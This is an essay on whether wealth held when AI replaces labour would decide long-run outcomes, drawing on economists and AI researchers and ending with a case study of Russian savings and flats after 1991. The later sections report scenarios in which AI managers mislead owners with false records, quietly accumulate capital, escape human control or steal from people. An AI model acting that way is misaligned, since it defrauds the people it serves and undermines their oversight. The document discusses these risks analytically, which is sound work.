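In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today. Under a simple model, it should have had a large effect. Whoever controls resources also controls what they produce, so patient investors should own a growing fraction of the world until they own nearly all of it. After that the distribution would stop changing, and somebody who received 1% of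 the world's resources might keep 1% for a very long time.

Christiano argues that this hasn't happened because people are the world's most important resource, and today's wealthy cannot own the next generation of people. But the owners of machines can also own the machines that those machines make. He thought machine intelligence might therefore bring the world close to the simple model, though he called this "very far from certain".

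In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argues that people with significant capital when AI replaces labour would have a permanent advantage over everyone else. Rich people have often lost to poorer rivals because talent is rare, hard to recognise and not always for sale. The Wright brothers, for example, had only the resources of a bicycle shop but beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. But anyone who can afford the computing power can copy an AI system, so an investment fund could pay for hundreds of AI-run start-ups without having to find human founders.

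Trammell and Patel add differences in returns, which Christiano's model leaves out. They also predict that the change would come once capital no longer needs workers. L Rudolf L has since written that many readers took his essay as advice about saving money, but he was more worried that governments and companies would lose their reasons to look after people.

### Which assets would gain

Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is about the worst asset to own during a leap in automation, because nobody uses one to make chips, robots or energy. Very rich people may bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches, but they won't want the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Land might become much more valuable if firms covered the world with solar panels and robot factories, but the land itself is usually a small part of a house's price. The median American house sells for $411,000,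 which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of that price is for the building, which wears out, or for being near other people. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

A house still shelters its owner even if it returns less than the stock market. A household without wages might need shelter more than investment growth, so a high expected return is not the only reason to keep an asset.

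Trammell and Patel expect company shares as a whole to pay larger dividends, but share prices could fall because higher interest rates make future dividends worth less today. Ignoring growth, a share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 when investors require a 5% return. If the dividend doubles to $10 but investors now require 20%, the share is worth $50. Someone living on the dividends would have twice the income, while someone forced to sell would get half as much.

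Trammell and Patel expect the largest gains to go to new firms built around AI, but picking those firms is hard. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded goods that could now travel cheaply, and much less went to railway owners. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander makes a similar point about IBM and Yahoo, which did not get rich from the computing and internet revolutions. He recommends index funds, which hold a small piece of every company in a market index, because missing the boom would cost far more than owning some of the wrong companies. He is more optimistic than Trammell and Patel about land. He thinks land on Earth and authentic works of art would soar in price if humanity spread into space, because nobody could make more of them.

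Imas asks whether AI will turn out more like electricity or social media. Electricity companies kept little of the value they created, and most of it went to their customers, while social media companies kept most of the value they created. If freely available AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, every firm could use powerful AI, and an ordinary index fund would capture much of the gain. If a few developers kept a long lead, investors would need to own shares in those developers to capture that gain.

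### Access to private companies

Ordinary savers cannot easily buy shares in private companies, which are not listed on a stock exchange. Much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand quickly, often while still private, so the gains go to founders, early employees and large investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' portion of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

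They attribute most of this rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Secret software is harder for outsiders to value than a haulage firm's lorries, and publishing the details would help competitors. Large investors can pay experts to investigate, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares.

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel gave the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in which the sultan of Oman could invest directly but an American could not invest through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account. Stock market listings have since weakened the example. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Index funds tracking $5.79 trillion of assets had ten trading days to buy its shares, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). ABC News' *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but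 your 401(k) won't* (2026) describes how savers would come to own the shares whether or not they had thought about it.

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) followed in November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. In *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, Revell (2026) expects retirement accounts to gain exposure through index funds over time.

These listings came late in the companies' growth. Private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, before ordinary savers could buy shares on an exchange. The shares opened at $111.50, so buyers at the offering price had gained 34% by the first trade. In October, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individuals.

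Trammell said on Patel's podcast that well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies is private, and he guessed that access would keep getting easier as AI cuts the cost of disclosure. He and Patel also think it might get harder if a few people owned nearly all the wealth, because companies list to reach more investors and everyone else's savings wouldn't be worth the cost of listing. The 2026 listings took place while small savers still had money worth raising, so they are little evidence of what would happen in an economy where most people didn't. They also do nothing for the more than two in five American families who own no shares.

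### Inheritance and trusts

Most people now save from their wages and spend the savings in retirement. Meanwhile, those savings pay for equipment that raises the next generation's wages. Without wages, young people would depend on what their parents gave them. Trammell and Patel argue that a child's wealth would then depend only on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction they passed on. Parents could no longer help a child get rich by passing on knowledge or good habits.

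The timing of gifts would matter too. If people lived much longer and parents kept their capital until they died, their children could be fairly poor for most of their lives and enormously rich at the end. At a return of 10% a year, fully reinvested, capital inherited at 70 would be worth about 17 times what it was worth when the heir was 40, but the heir would have spent those 30 years without it.

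Rich families could protect a fortune from a careless heir by using a trust, in which managers hold the assets and limit how quickly heirs can spend them. Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to spread, perhaps with AI agents that can bind themselves to a policy more reliably than people can. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. American law generally makes them spend 5% of their assets a year, so a foundation earning 30% would still grow by about 25%.

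Zvi doubts that inheritance would matter at all, because he expects medicine in such a world to have ended ageing. The original owners could then keep their fortunes indefinitely, with no heirs to divide or squander them, which would make early ownership even more important.

### Countries without much capital

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers and little equipment, so imported machines and techniques quickly raise productivity. Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 argument by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that this advantage disappears when capital can easily replace labour, because a robot would produce about as much in a poor country as in a rich one. If one country had $10,000 of capital per person and another had $100,000, and both earned the same return and reinvested the same share of it,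 the second would stay ten times as rich.

Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. L Rudolf L adds that rich countries would have less reason to admit immigrants, since the main benefit of immigration is the work immigrants do. He fears something like a global caste system based on country of birth.

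On the podcast, Trammell urged poor countries to start buying into the global economy now, through state investment funds or subsidies for citizens who buy shares. Even small holdings could pay for a lot of consumption if returns became very high. Patel guessed that Nigeria owns little of Anthropic or of SK Hynix, the Korean memory-chip maker, and doubted that an American share index would be enough. Imas was more hopeful. Mobile banking spread further in Nigeria than in Germany, and he thought cheap AI might let poor countries skip stages of development in the same way. Skipping a stage would raise their output, but their residents would still need to own the machines to receive the income from them.

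### Why early fortunes might still break up

Most great fortunes of the past did not last. When Patel asked why the Rockefellers' descendants do not own everything, Trammell cited what economists call dissipation shocks, such as heirs who squander money and foundations that spend it. Patel also argued that, before index funds, a family had no easy way to own a slice of the whole economy. A few companies have produced most of the growth, and a family that missed them fell behind.

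Trusts, index funds and longer lives would make both problems less likely. Imas replied that most people eventually have enough, and that tycoons have tended to spend their money on things others admire, such as libraries. Trammell and Patel think a few exceptions would be enough to concentrate wealth, because those people's fortunes would outgrow everyone else's. The arithmetic seems right, but those few would have to avoid ruin, and their property would have to stay secure, for a very long time.

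Fortunes could recover from being divided among large families. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. But a fortune growing at 9% a year quadruples in about 16 years, which is less than a generation. Alexander notes that new technology might let rich people have thousands of children, but he doubts this would matter much, since other rich people would keep their fortunes whole.

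New kinds of capital are a more serious threat to early fortunes. In a comment on Trammell's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that rapid change would create assets that people could not easily recognise or buy, and that AI systems would know more about these assets than human investors. He expects AI systems to end up with almost all capital. Suppose that every year new firms add 5% of total market value, and that their founders or AI managers keep all of it. An investor who began with 1% of the market and reinvested everything would own less than 0.1% after 50 years. Christiano had also warned that influence might shift to machines with alien values during the transition. Whether an early fortune lasted would then depend on whether its owner could keep buying new kinds of assets at a fair price.

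People who lose their wealth might live on gifts from those who kept theirs. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander argues that a future in which a few oligarchs own everything is unlikely, and that everyone else would be fine even if it happened. He cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gifts could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. That would take 16 years if wealth doubled annually, but nearly four centuries at 3% growth. One of his readers objected that generosity towards distant strangers may be a product of present-day Western culture and might not survive such an upheaval. Even if it did, the recipients would depend on the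 donors' goodwill.

People without capital could acquire some by saving part of a state payment. Alexander imagines returns of 1,000-fold a year at the start and a universal basic income of $50,000. Anyone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. Somebody who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion, still 40,000 times as much, but the saver would not be poor. However, the higher the return, the less a household can catch up by saving later. At less extreme returns, saving $5,000 a year forever is worth the same as owning $50,000 today if capital earns 10% a year, but only $10,000 if it earns 50%.

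Alexander therefore suspects that the largest wealth gaps might be between generations. People alive at the start could invest for a thousand years, while someone born at the end of that time would begin with one year's payment.

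## Whether property or politics would decide who gets what

An early fortune would last a thousand years only if ownership kept bringing in income and that income could still buy things people wanted. Some writers expect AI to make goods so plentiful that money probably wouldn't matter. Others expect some goods to stay scarce but doubt that ownership would protect anybody. They think governments might stop serving people whose work they don't need, or that owners might lose control of companies run by AI managers far more capable than they are.

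### Wages, ownership and entitlement

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine wages, income from property and the payments a government decides people are entitled to in one formula for a country's disposable income, which simplifies to:

income = wages × (1 − wage tax) + capital income × fraction residents own × (1 − capital tax) + state payments

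Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year, of which $100 billion goes to workers and $900 billion to the owners of machines. If residents own a third of the machines, they receive $400 billion before taxes and state payments, $100 billion from work and $300 billion from machines. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to the residents whether the other $600 billion goes to foreign investors or to AI systems that own themselves.

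Many people already live mainly on state payments. A retired American bus driver who rents her flat and owns no shares, for example, may depend on Social Security. She can't sell her pension or legally borrow against it, so she can't lose it to a bad investment or a swindler, but Congress could cut it. If she had shares instead, she could sell them or leave them to her daughter, but she could also lose them. Disabled people who have never been able to work often depend on the state even more, without having paid in beforehand.

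### Whether money would stop mattering

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that if AI can do every job, robots can supply everyone with food, clothing and any service they can imagine. He asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they already meet every material desire. L Rudolf L has heard many people say that money won't matter after AGI, and thinks this is most likely completely wrong.

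An economy can produce enough for everyone without everyone getting enough. Someone with no income cannot buy a loaf of bread even if it costs a cent. But as output grows, supporting that person takes a much smaller share of it. Giving everyone $45,000 a year takes half of output in a country that produces $90,000 per head, and 5% if output grows tenfold.

Cheap machine-made goods and services would not help a family much if land and energy became expensive. Suppose a family spends $40,000 a year, with $25,000 going to things machines can make, such as clothes, films and medical advice, and $15,000 to land and energy, including the land under its home. If the machine-made things fall in price by 99%, the family can buy the same amount of them for $250. If land and energy double in price, its total spending is $30,250 and it is better off than before. If they triple, it needs $45,250 and is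 worse off.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that land, energy, computing power and robots would stay valuable because governments and large companies would want them for their own purposes. It expects landlords and energy companies to prosper while café chains and marketing firms become irrelevant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this demand could leave people short of necessities in a rich economy. For example, a landowner who earns $300 an acre growing wheat would accept a data centre's offer of $1,000 an acre to cover the field with solar panels, unless bread became much more expensive. Producers might also stop making some goods once too few people could pay for them. The same people might have unlimited entertainment, because the computing needed to produce it would be cheap.

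This danger is probably not immediate, because natural resources earn a small share of world income, and Trammell and Patel think it could be a long time before these resources limit growth. The abundance argument is therefore most convincing early in an automated economy. But that period could be short, since an economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after a decade.

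However much output grows, only one household can own the best house in town. Thompson argues that people judge their lives by comparison with others, and that social media has made them feel poorer by giving them more people to compare themselves with. He thinks Trammell and Patel are mostly worrying about this kind of discontent. Envy is part of the problem, but very rich people also buy land, energy and political influence, which can make others worse off even if they never compare themselves with anyone.

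### When governments no longer need workers

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the position of those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages has good reason to build schools, because educated workers pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies, it would lose that reason.

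Many scholars also trace democracy itself to workers' economic power. In a version that Trammell and Patel attribute to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, industrialisation made employers dependent on large numbers of workers, who lived close together in cities and could organise. Strikes then cost elites enough that they conceded political rights. Trammell and Ho add that employers needed literate workers and that literacy made organising easier. If this account is right, people who lost their economic power to machines could later lose their political power too.

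Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from workers to soldiers, police officers and officials. Rulers can't mistreat the population too badly while their soldiers are drawn from it, because soldiers may refuse orders or let a revolt succeed. Automated forces would have no such ties to the population. Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that governments built welfare states partly to ward off socialist revolution. He argues that elites who no longer depended on workers would have no incentive to support a basic income, though he presents this as an unlikely, catastrophic outcome.

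The nearest comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, drawing on research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in autocracies like Oman provided generous welfare to head off credible threats of revolt.

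Two countries are too few to show what usually happens. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports that most published studies are consistent with resource wealth doing harm, but that researchers disagree about how. An earlier version, Ross (2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The effect on democracy is more contested. Some researchers find no harm from oil when they compare each country with its own past, while others find harm in the same data.

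Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is still one of the world's most successful democracies. Drago and Laine point out that it had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found any oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

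On this evidence, the political system a country has when wages collapse would matter a great deal. Oil states are an imperfect guide, though, and could make the prospects under AI look either too bad or too good. Many were poor and badly governed when the oil money arrived, unlike most of the countries where AI companies are based. But even the worst of them still needed guards and port workers, and Drago and Laine expect AI to replace those people too. They also note that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries that AI would not give them.

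Changes in the make-up of tax revenue would give some warning. Drago and Laine report that company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and say that a shift towards the share found in oil states would show that the problem had begun. Norway's share is 30%, which suggests that such a shift would be a reason for concern but not proof that a government had stopped serving its citizens.

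### Why payments to people who don't work could last

Trammell and Ho think the argument from lost economic power may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is worth little to employers, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. Governments have kept making these payments for generations, although they could save a great deal by ending them.

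Trammell and Ho suggest that rich taxpayers might go on paying because their taxes fund enforcement against one another. Suppose ten owners each pay $10 in tax, part of which funds the courts. If one stops paying, the other nine still fund a court that fines her $50, so stopping alone leaves her $40 worse off. The same applies to each of the others, so the payments can continue indefinitely even if none of the ten cares about the recipients. But each would gain $10 if all ten stopped together. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that owners could keep up voluntary gifts to everyone else in the same way, and that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end the arrangement. They know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

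The example of pensioners is weaker evidence than it seems. Pensioners vote in large numbers, they paid taxes when they worked, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day. In a fully automated economy, the main taxpayers would be owners who never expected to need the payments themselves. Support for people disabled from birth is a closer parallel, since few taxpayers expect to need it, but it costs much less than supporting a whole population would.

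Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage hard work and enterprise, and this incentive would no longer be necessary. Voters also tend to regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

Collecting the tax would be harder, because owners could invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country then has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and after a year at most if it is 100%. Unless governments agreed on tax rates, they could therefore lose their tax base fastest in the economy where people depended most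 on state payments.

In discussing whether democracy would last, Trammell and Patel distinguish between people being "necessary for production" and being "sufficient for destruction". Workers have power because they can stop production by striking, but people might also have power because they could do damage, and new technology could spread that ability widely. They add that societies could arrange for citizens to have enough power to demand a say, just as people now go to the gym for the fitness that manual work used to give them. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment with a switch that shuts it down, so that people could withdraw machines as they now withdraw labour.

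No one has worked out how to do this safely. A population able to wreck power stations would have a strong bargaining position, but so would any small group of fanatics within it. Drago and Laine also expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make uprisings hopeless. Trammell and Patel claim only that democratic control would be possible, and they warn against assuming it would happen by default.

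Even reliable payments would weaken citizens politically, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens' cooperation, but citizens who received AI profits from the government would depend on it instead. It could, for example, stop paying people who joined a protest. This is one argument for giving people capital instead of cash, although a government able to stop payments could probably also confiscate shares.

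### Whether owners would keep control of their capital

Economists usually take secure property for granted. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, observes that a property right is often just a row in a database that a government or company maintains. The right has effect because the state can detect violations, has the force to stop them and is willing to use it. Somebody who owns 1% of an automated company needs to know what the company earns, notice if its managers sell a valuable patent to themselves for a tenth of its worth, and persuade a court to reverse the sale. If the accounts were too complicated for any human to follow, or if AI made convincing false records easy to produce, the owner might not learn about the sale.

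The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that managers already have much more practical control than shareholders. Managers know the business and concentrate on it, while an index-fund investor owns a little of hundreds of companies and has little reason to study any of them. Shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. If AI systems ran the companies and could think faster and coordinate better than the shareholders, people might lose real control long before they lost legal ownership.

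Millidge also thinks ownership would gradually shift towards AI systems. Suppose an AI system can earn $100 by renting a machine, but the human owner doesn't know this and charges the market rent of $70. The AI system keeps $30, which it can invest. To prevent this, owners would have to know what every machine was worth to every user and charge exactly that. Millidge says feudal landlords came close because farmland gave predictable harvests and tenants had nowhere else to go, but they couldn't do the same with factories, whose profits they didn't understand. If only 1% of the gains went to AI systems in each round of investment, the original owners' share would halve after 69 rounds.

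Millidge's main historical example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. This is good evidence that a ruling class can own most of the capital and still lose its position when a new kind of capital appears, but weaker evidence that owners would become poor, which Millidge doesn't claim. He expects people who invest well to grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and he expects human political power to outlast human economic power. If a family's wealth grew 20-fold while the economy grew 200-fold, the family could buy far more manufactured goods, but it would have a tenth of its former share of the economy and might be outbid for land.

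Ownership can drift to AI systems only if they can keep what they earn. Millidge wants to prevent this by not building AI agents that can support and copy themselves without human oversight, and sees little commercial reason to build them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by contrast, proposes a legal form of company for AI agents, the "A-corp". It accepts that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, but argues that the gains from automation would otherwise probably go to the few companies that own the technology. Its safeguard is that humans would still vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose much of its influence once governments depend on AI for revenue, security and administration. The disagreement about AI ownership is therefore largely about whether democracy would survive the loss of workers' economic power.

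Thompson doubts that the question would arise in this form, because he finds it odd to suppose that AI could become capable of everything and still be under human control, with property laws "as commonly understood in 2025". He thinks it more realistic that AI would escape human control. If the world did move towards abundance instead, he expects people's idea of property rights to change considerably. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers a gentler possibility, in which benevolent superintelligences level out human inequalities. He isn't optimistic, because AI companies would have to tell their systems to act on their own moral judgement.

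Even if AI systems pursued their own ends, competition among them might preserve human property. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that can get resources by trading with people or stealing from them. When several such systems compete and people can move between them, each has a reason to limit its theft, because stealing too much drives its victims away. People who could not leave would not have that protection.

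Owners might not have to understand everything themselves to keep their wealth. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to five-year-olds, whom adults can easily influence or exploit, and suggests that humans might need legal protection similar to children's. Some five-year-olds own large fortunes today and usually keep them because a trustee manages the money and a court supervises the trustee. People could perhaps own capital the same way through AI advisers, but the advisers would need to be loyal and at least as capable as the systems trying to take the money.

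### The conditions under which wealth would decide

Wealth decides who gets something scarce only when the seller gives it to the highest bidder. Governments don't always allow this. American national parks, for example, use lotteries to hand out permits for some crowded trails, and a billionaire has the same chance as anyone else. A government could distribute land or energy in a similar way, and then political decisions would matter more than ownership.

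Taxes determine how much wealth matters for everything that is for sale. Suppose nobody earns a wage, the average person receives $100,000 a year from capital, and the government taxes this income at a flat rate and shares the proceeds equally. Leaving aside any effect of the tax on investment, incomes would be:

| Tax rate | Person with no capital | Person with ten times the average |
|---|---|---|
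| 10% | $10,000 | $910,000 |
| 60% | $60,000 | $460,000 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $190,000 |

At a tax rate of 10%, the richer person could outbid the other for almost anything, while at 90% the richer person would have about twice as much as the other. Private property exists in every row, but its value to its owner depends largely on the tax rate, which is a political choice.

Owners also need a state strong enough to protect their property and restrained enough not to take it. Great wealth did not protect the shareholders of the oil company Yukos when the Russian state seized it. Under full automation, owners would also need accurate reports from the machines that ran their companies. They would need either laws that stopped AI systems from accumulating capital or holdings that grew fast enough for them to compete with those systems for land and energy.

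If all this held, people without capital would depend on transfers, while those with capital could be secure for generations. If courts and records worked but taxes were high, most people could live reasonably well without owning much. If the state stopped protecting ordinary people, their pensions and shares would be worth little. Property they already occupied and used, such as a house with a vegetable garden, might be harder to take away quietly than an entry in a database, though it could still be taken by force.

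## Russian savings and flats after 1991

Russia in the 1990s is a good test of whether a home is harder to lose than an asset that exists as an entry in someone else's records. Households had bank savings, and the government then gave them vouchers and offered them ownership of the flats they lived in.

| Asset | What households had | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank savings | Rouble deposits, often built up over decades | Inflation destroyed almost all their value by 1995, and the state has repaid a tiny part |
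| Flats | The right to take over a state flat free of charge | Most families who took a flat kept it |
| Vouchers | One certificate per citizen | Most of the shares passed to managers and outside investors within a few years |

### How inflation destroyed the savings

In 1990 the financial assets of Russian households, mostly savings accounts, were worth 70 to 80% of a year's national income, according to Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to oligarchs*. That is roughly nine months of everything the country earned. Their rounded inflation rates for the next five years show what happened to it. A price rise of 150% multiplies prices by 2.5, and a rise of 1,500% multiplies them by 16:

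| Year | Inflation | Prices multiplied by | Price level (end of 1990 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 150% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1992 | 1,500% | 16 | 40 |
| 1993 | 900% | 10 | 400 |
| 1994 | 300% | 4 | 1,600 |
| 1995 | 150% | 2.5 | 4,000 |

Prices therefore rose about 4,000-fold in five years. Novokmet and his co-authors estimate a rise of nearly 5,000-fold from 1990 to 1996, which is consistent with this figure because prices rose another 20 to 30% in 1996. Ignoring interest, 5,000 roubles in the bank at the end of 1990 would buy only as much five years later as 1.25 roubles had bought before, or a few loaves of bread at Soviet prices. The savings had already lost 97.5% of their value by the end of 1992.

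The Moscow Times' *Crisis Plan Angers Soviet Depositors* describes Nadezhda Snychkova's family. Her mother had worked for decades to save for a three-room flat, but lost the savings after the Soviet government froze deposits on 20 June 1991. Many years later, the two women and Snychkova's daughter were sharing one room on the edge of Moscow. Some people must have been able to withdraw money despite the freeze, because the later compensation rules cover accounts closed in 1992 and 1993, but by then a withdrawal bought very little.

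### Why the state could not protect deposits

Soviet citizens could keep their savings in cash, state bonds or the state savings bank, but they could not buy shares or legally hold dollars. Shops were short of goods people wanted, and the state held prices down, so unspent roubles piled up.

The government borrowed the deposits and spent them. According to *Gorbachev reform*, its debt against the public's deposits rose from 29.2 billion roubles in 1975 to 185.5 billion in 1989. An ordinary bank lends some of its money to businesses whose takings rise with prices, which lets it pay savers more when inflation is high. The Soviet savings bank depended on one borrower, the government, whose debt was fixed in roubles. According to *Stages of Development of Sberbank as a Reflection of Changes*, the State Bank began charging the government 5% a year for the use of deposits in April 1991. Prices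 rose by 63.5% that month.

The Soviet government tried once to compensate savers. When it raised retail prices in the spring of 1991, it added 40% to deposits, so a saver with 1,000 roubles had 1,400. By the end of 1991, the saver needed about 2,500 roubles to buy what 1,000 had bought at the start of the year. Savers could use the first 200 roubles of the extra money straight away, but had to leave the rest in a special account for three years. A saver with 6,000 roubles received 2,400, of which 2,200 went into the special account. Prices rose 160-fold between the end of 1991 and the end of 1993, so when the waiting period was nearly over, those 2,200 roubles bought what about 14 roubles had bought two years earlier.

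The state had no money for anything more generous. In late November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, State Bank chairman Viktor Gerashchenko warned in a report republished by Interfax (2021) that the bank had 3 billion roubles left, enough for a day or two of government spending. He said it would have to stop paying even the army unless the Soviet parliament approved a loan of 90.5 billion roubles to the finance ministry.

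If Russia had promised in 1992 to raise deposits in line with prices, it would have had to find goods worth about three-quarters of a year's national income while output was falling steeply. Printing the roubles instead would have pushed prices up further and reduced the value of the compensation. The government could have spread the loss differently, for example by protecting small accounts first, but it could hardly have avoided the loss altogether, because the deposits were claims on goods the economy had never produced.

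### What the state paid back

In May 1995 Russia passed a law that guaranteed the value of savings deposited before 20 June 1991 and recognised them as public debt. President Boris Yeltsin faced an election a year later, with an approval rating of about 3%, according to *Stages of Development of Sberbank*. The first payments, in May 1996, went only to depositors born before 1916, about 2% of the population. Each could receive up to a million roubles, or about $200, which was half the price of a colour television.

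Later governments widened the scheme and used a formula:

compensation = balance on 20 June 1991 × age factor × closing factor − earlier payments

The age factor is 3 for people born in 1945 or earlier and 2 for those born between 1946 and 1991. The closing factor rises from 0.6 for accounts closed in 1992 to 1 for accounts closed in 1996 or later. People who closed their accounts before the end of 1991 get nothing. In a worked example in the Sberbank history, a man born in 1960 had 3,000 roubles in his account and closed it in 1994. He is entitled to 3,000 × 2 × 0.8 = 4,800 roubles, which was worth $64 in 2020. The history calculates that his deposit had been worth about 84 times as much in dollars, but it uses the official Soviet exchange rate, at which ordinary people could not buy dollars. At the black-market rate it reports, about 30 roubles to the dollar, the deposit was worth $99.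 The official rate overstates his loss, although the black-market rate almost certainly understates it.

Interfax's *Комитет ГД поддержал перенос до 2030 г. вопроса о компенсации вкладов* (2026) reports government figures showing that the guaranteed savings come to 345.5 billion roubles in 1991 prices, and that full repayment in 2026 would have cost 66.8 trillion, or about 190 present-day roubles for each rouble saved. A depositor who receives two or three roubles for each one saved is getting between 1 and 1.6% of what full repayment would give.

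Much of the difference comes from delay. In 1998 Russia replaced every thousand old roubles with one new rouble, so two new roubles equal 2,000 old ones. Prices in 1996 were almost 5,000 times their 1990 level, so a payment of 2,000 old roubles that year would have restored about 40% of what a saver's rouble could buy in 1990.

Savers have been unable to enforce the debt. Every year since 2003, parliament has suspended the law that would set the full amount, for lack of money, and in October 2026 a parliamentary committee backed putting the question off until 2030. In its appeal ruling (*Апелляционное определение*), Russia's Supreme Court (2026) rejected a case brought by 80 people who argued that the state had promised to restore purchasing power. The court said that no law in force set a source of funds or a timetable for doing so, and that legislators could limit the guarantee to what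 the state could afford. It relied on an earlier Constitutional Court decision that honouring one group's rights must not do too much harm to the budget on which everyone else depends.

The government has sometimes spent substantial sums on partial payments. It planned 115 billion roubles ($3.7 billion) for 2010 (The Moscow Times, *Sberbank Savings Payback*, 2010). For 2027 it has proposed 1.88 billion roubles (Kashevarova, *В ГД разъяснили, как получить компенсацию по вкладу СССР*, 2026). That is less than 3 roubles for every 100,000 that full repayment would cost, though many savers or their heirs have presumably already collected partial payments of two or three times their balance.

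Few households could replace what they had lost, even though most adults still had jobs. Guriev and Rachinsky (2006), in *The Evolution of Personal Wealth in the Former Soviet Union*, show that between 1994 and 2001 the poorer half of Russians saved almost nothing or spent more than they earned. Only the best-paid quarter saved much. Recorded household financial assets were only 20 to 30% of national income in the late 1990s, and in 2008, after a decade-long stock market boom, they were still slightly below their 1990 level. Novokmet and his co-authors think recorded assets stayed low mainly because a few rich Russians kept their new financial wealth abroad, where it isn't counted in official statistics.

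### How tenants became owners

Most Russians in towns lived in flats belonging to the state or to the enterprise they worked for. They paid very little rent, and a landlord could rarely evict them. From the early 1990s tenants could apply to own their flat, free or for a symbolic fee. Owners could sell the flat, let it or leave it to their children.

The right to privatize housing had no deadline at first. Yemtsov (2007) reports in *Housing Privatization and Household Wealth in Transition* that it stayed open until a new housing code came into force in the mid-2000s. Lawmakers then postponed the deadline several times and abolished the deadline in 2017.

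The value of private housing rose from less than 50% of national income in 1990 to 250% at the peak of the property boom in 2008 and 2009, then fell to about 200% by 2015. *From Communism to Capitalism*, a companion paper by Novokmet, Piketty and colleagues (2018), puts the 2015 figure at about 170%. On either estimate, the increase from 1990 to 2015 was well over 100% of national income, compared with the 70 to 80% that households had held in financial assets.

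Only part of that increase made households better off. A family that took ownership of its flat still had the same rooms. Guriev and Rachinsky describe the reform as turning a right to use a flat into a right to own it, so part of the new wealth had existed before without appearing in any statistics. Builders also added homes, and living space per person grew by 20% between 1990 and 2004. Much of the rest of the increase came from higher prices, which benefited people who still owned their flats when prices rose.

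### Why most families kept their flats

A family that owned its flat could keep it without doing anything more. If it sold the flat, it would need somewhere else to live, and another flat in the same district would cost about as much as the sale had raised. A household short of cash could sell a privatisation voucher without losing its home, so it had good reason to sell the voucher first.

People also understood their flats much better than their vouchers. Few could have said in 1992 what a flat would sell for, because there had hardly been a market, and Yemtsov says that plausible prices were out of the question at the time. But a tenant knew whether the roof leaked and how long it took to get to work. Novokmet et al. note that households found it very difficult to price vouchers or to know what to do with them.

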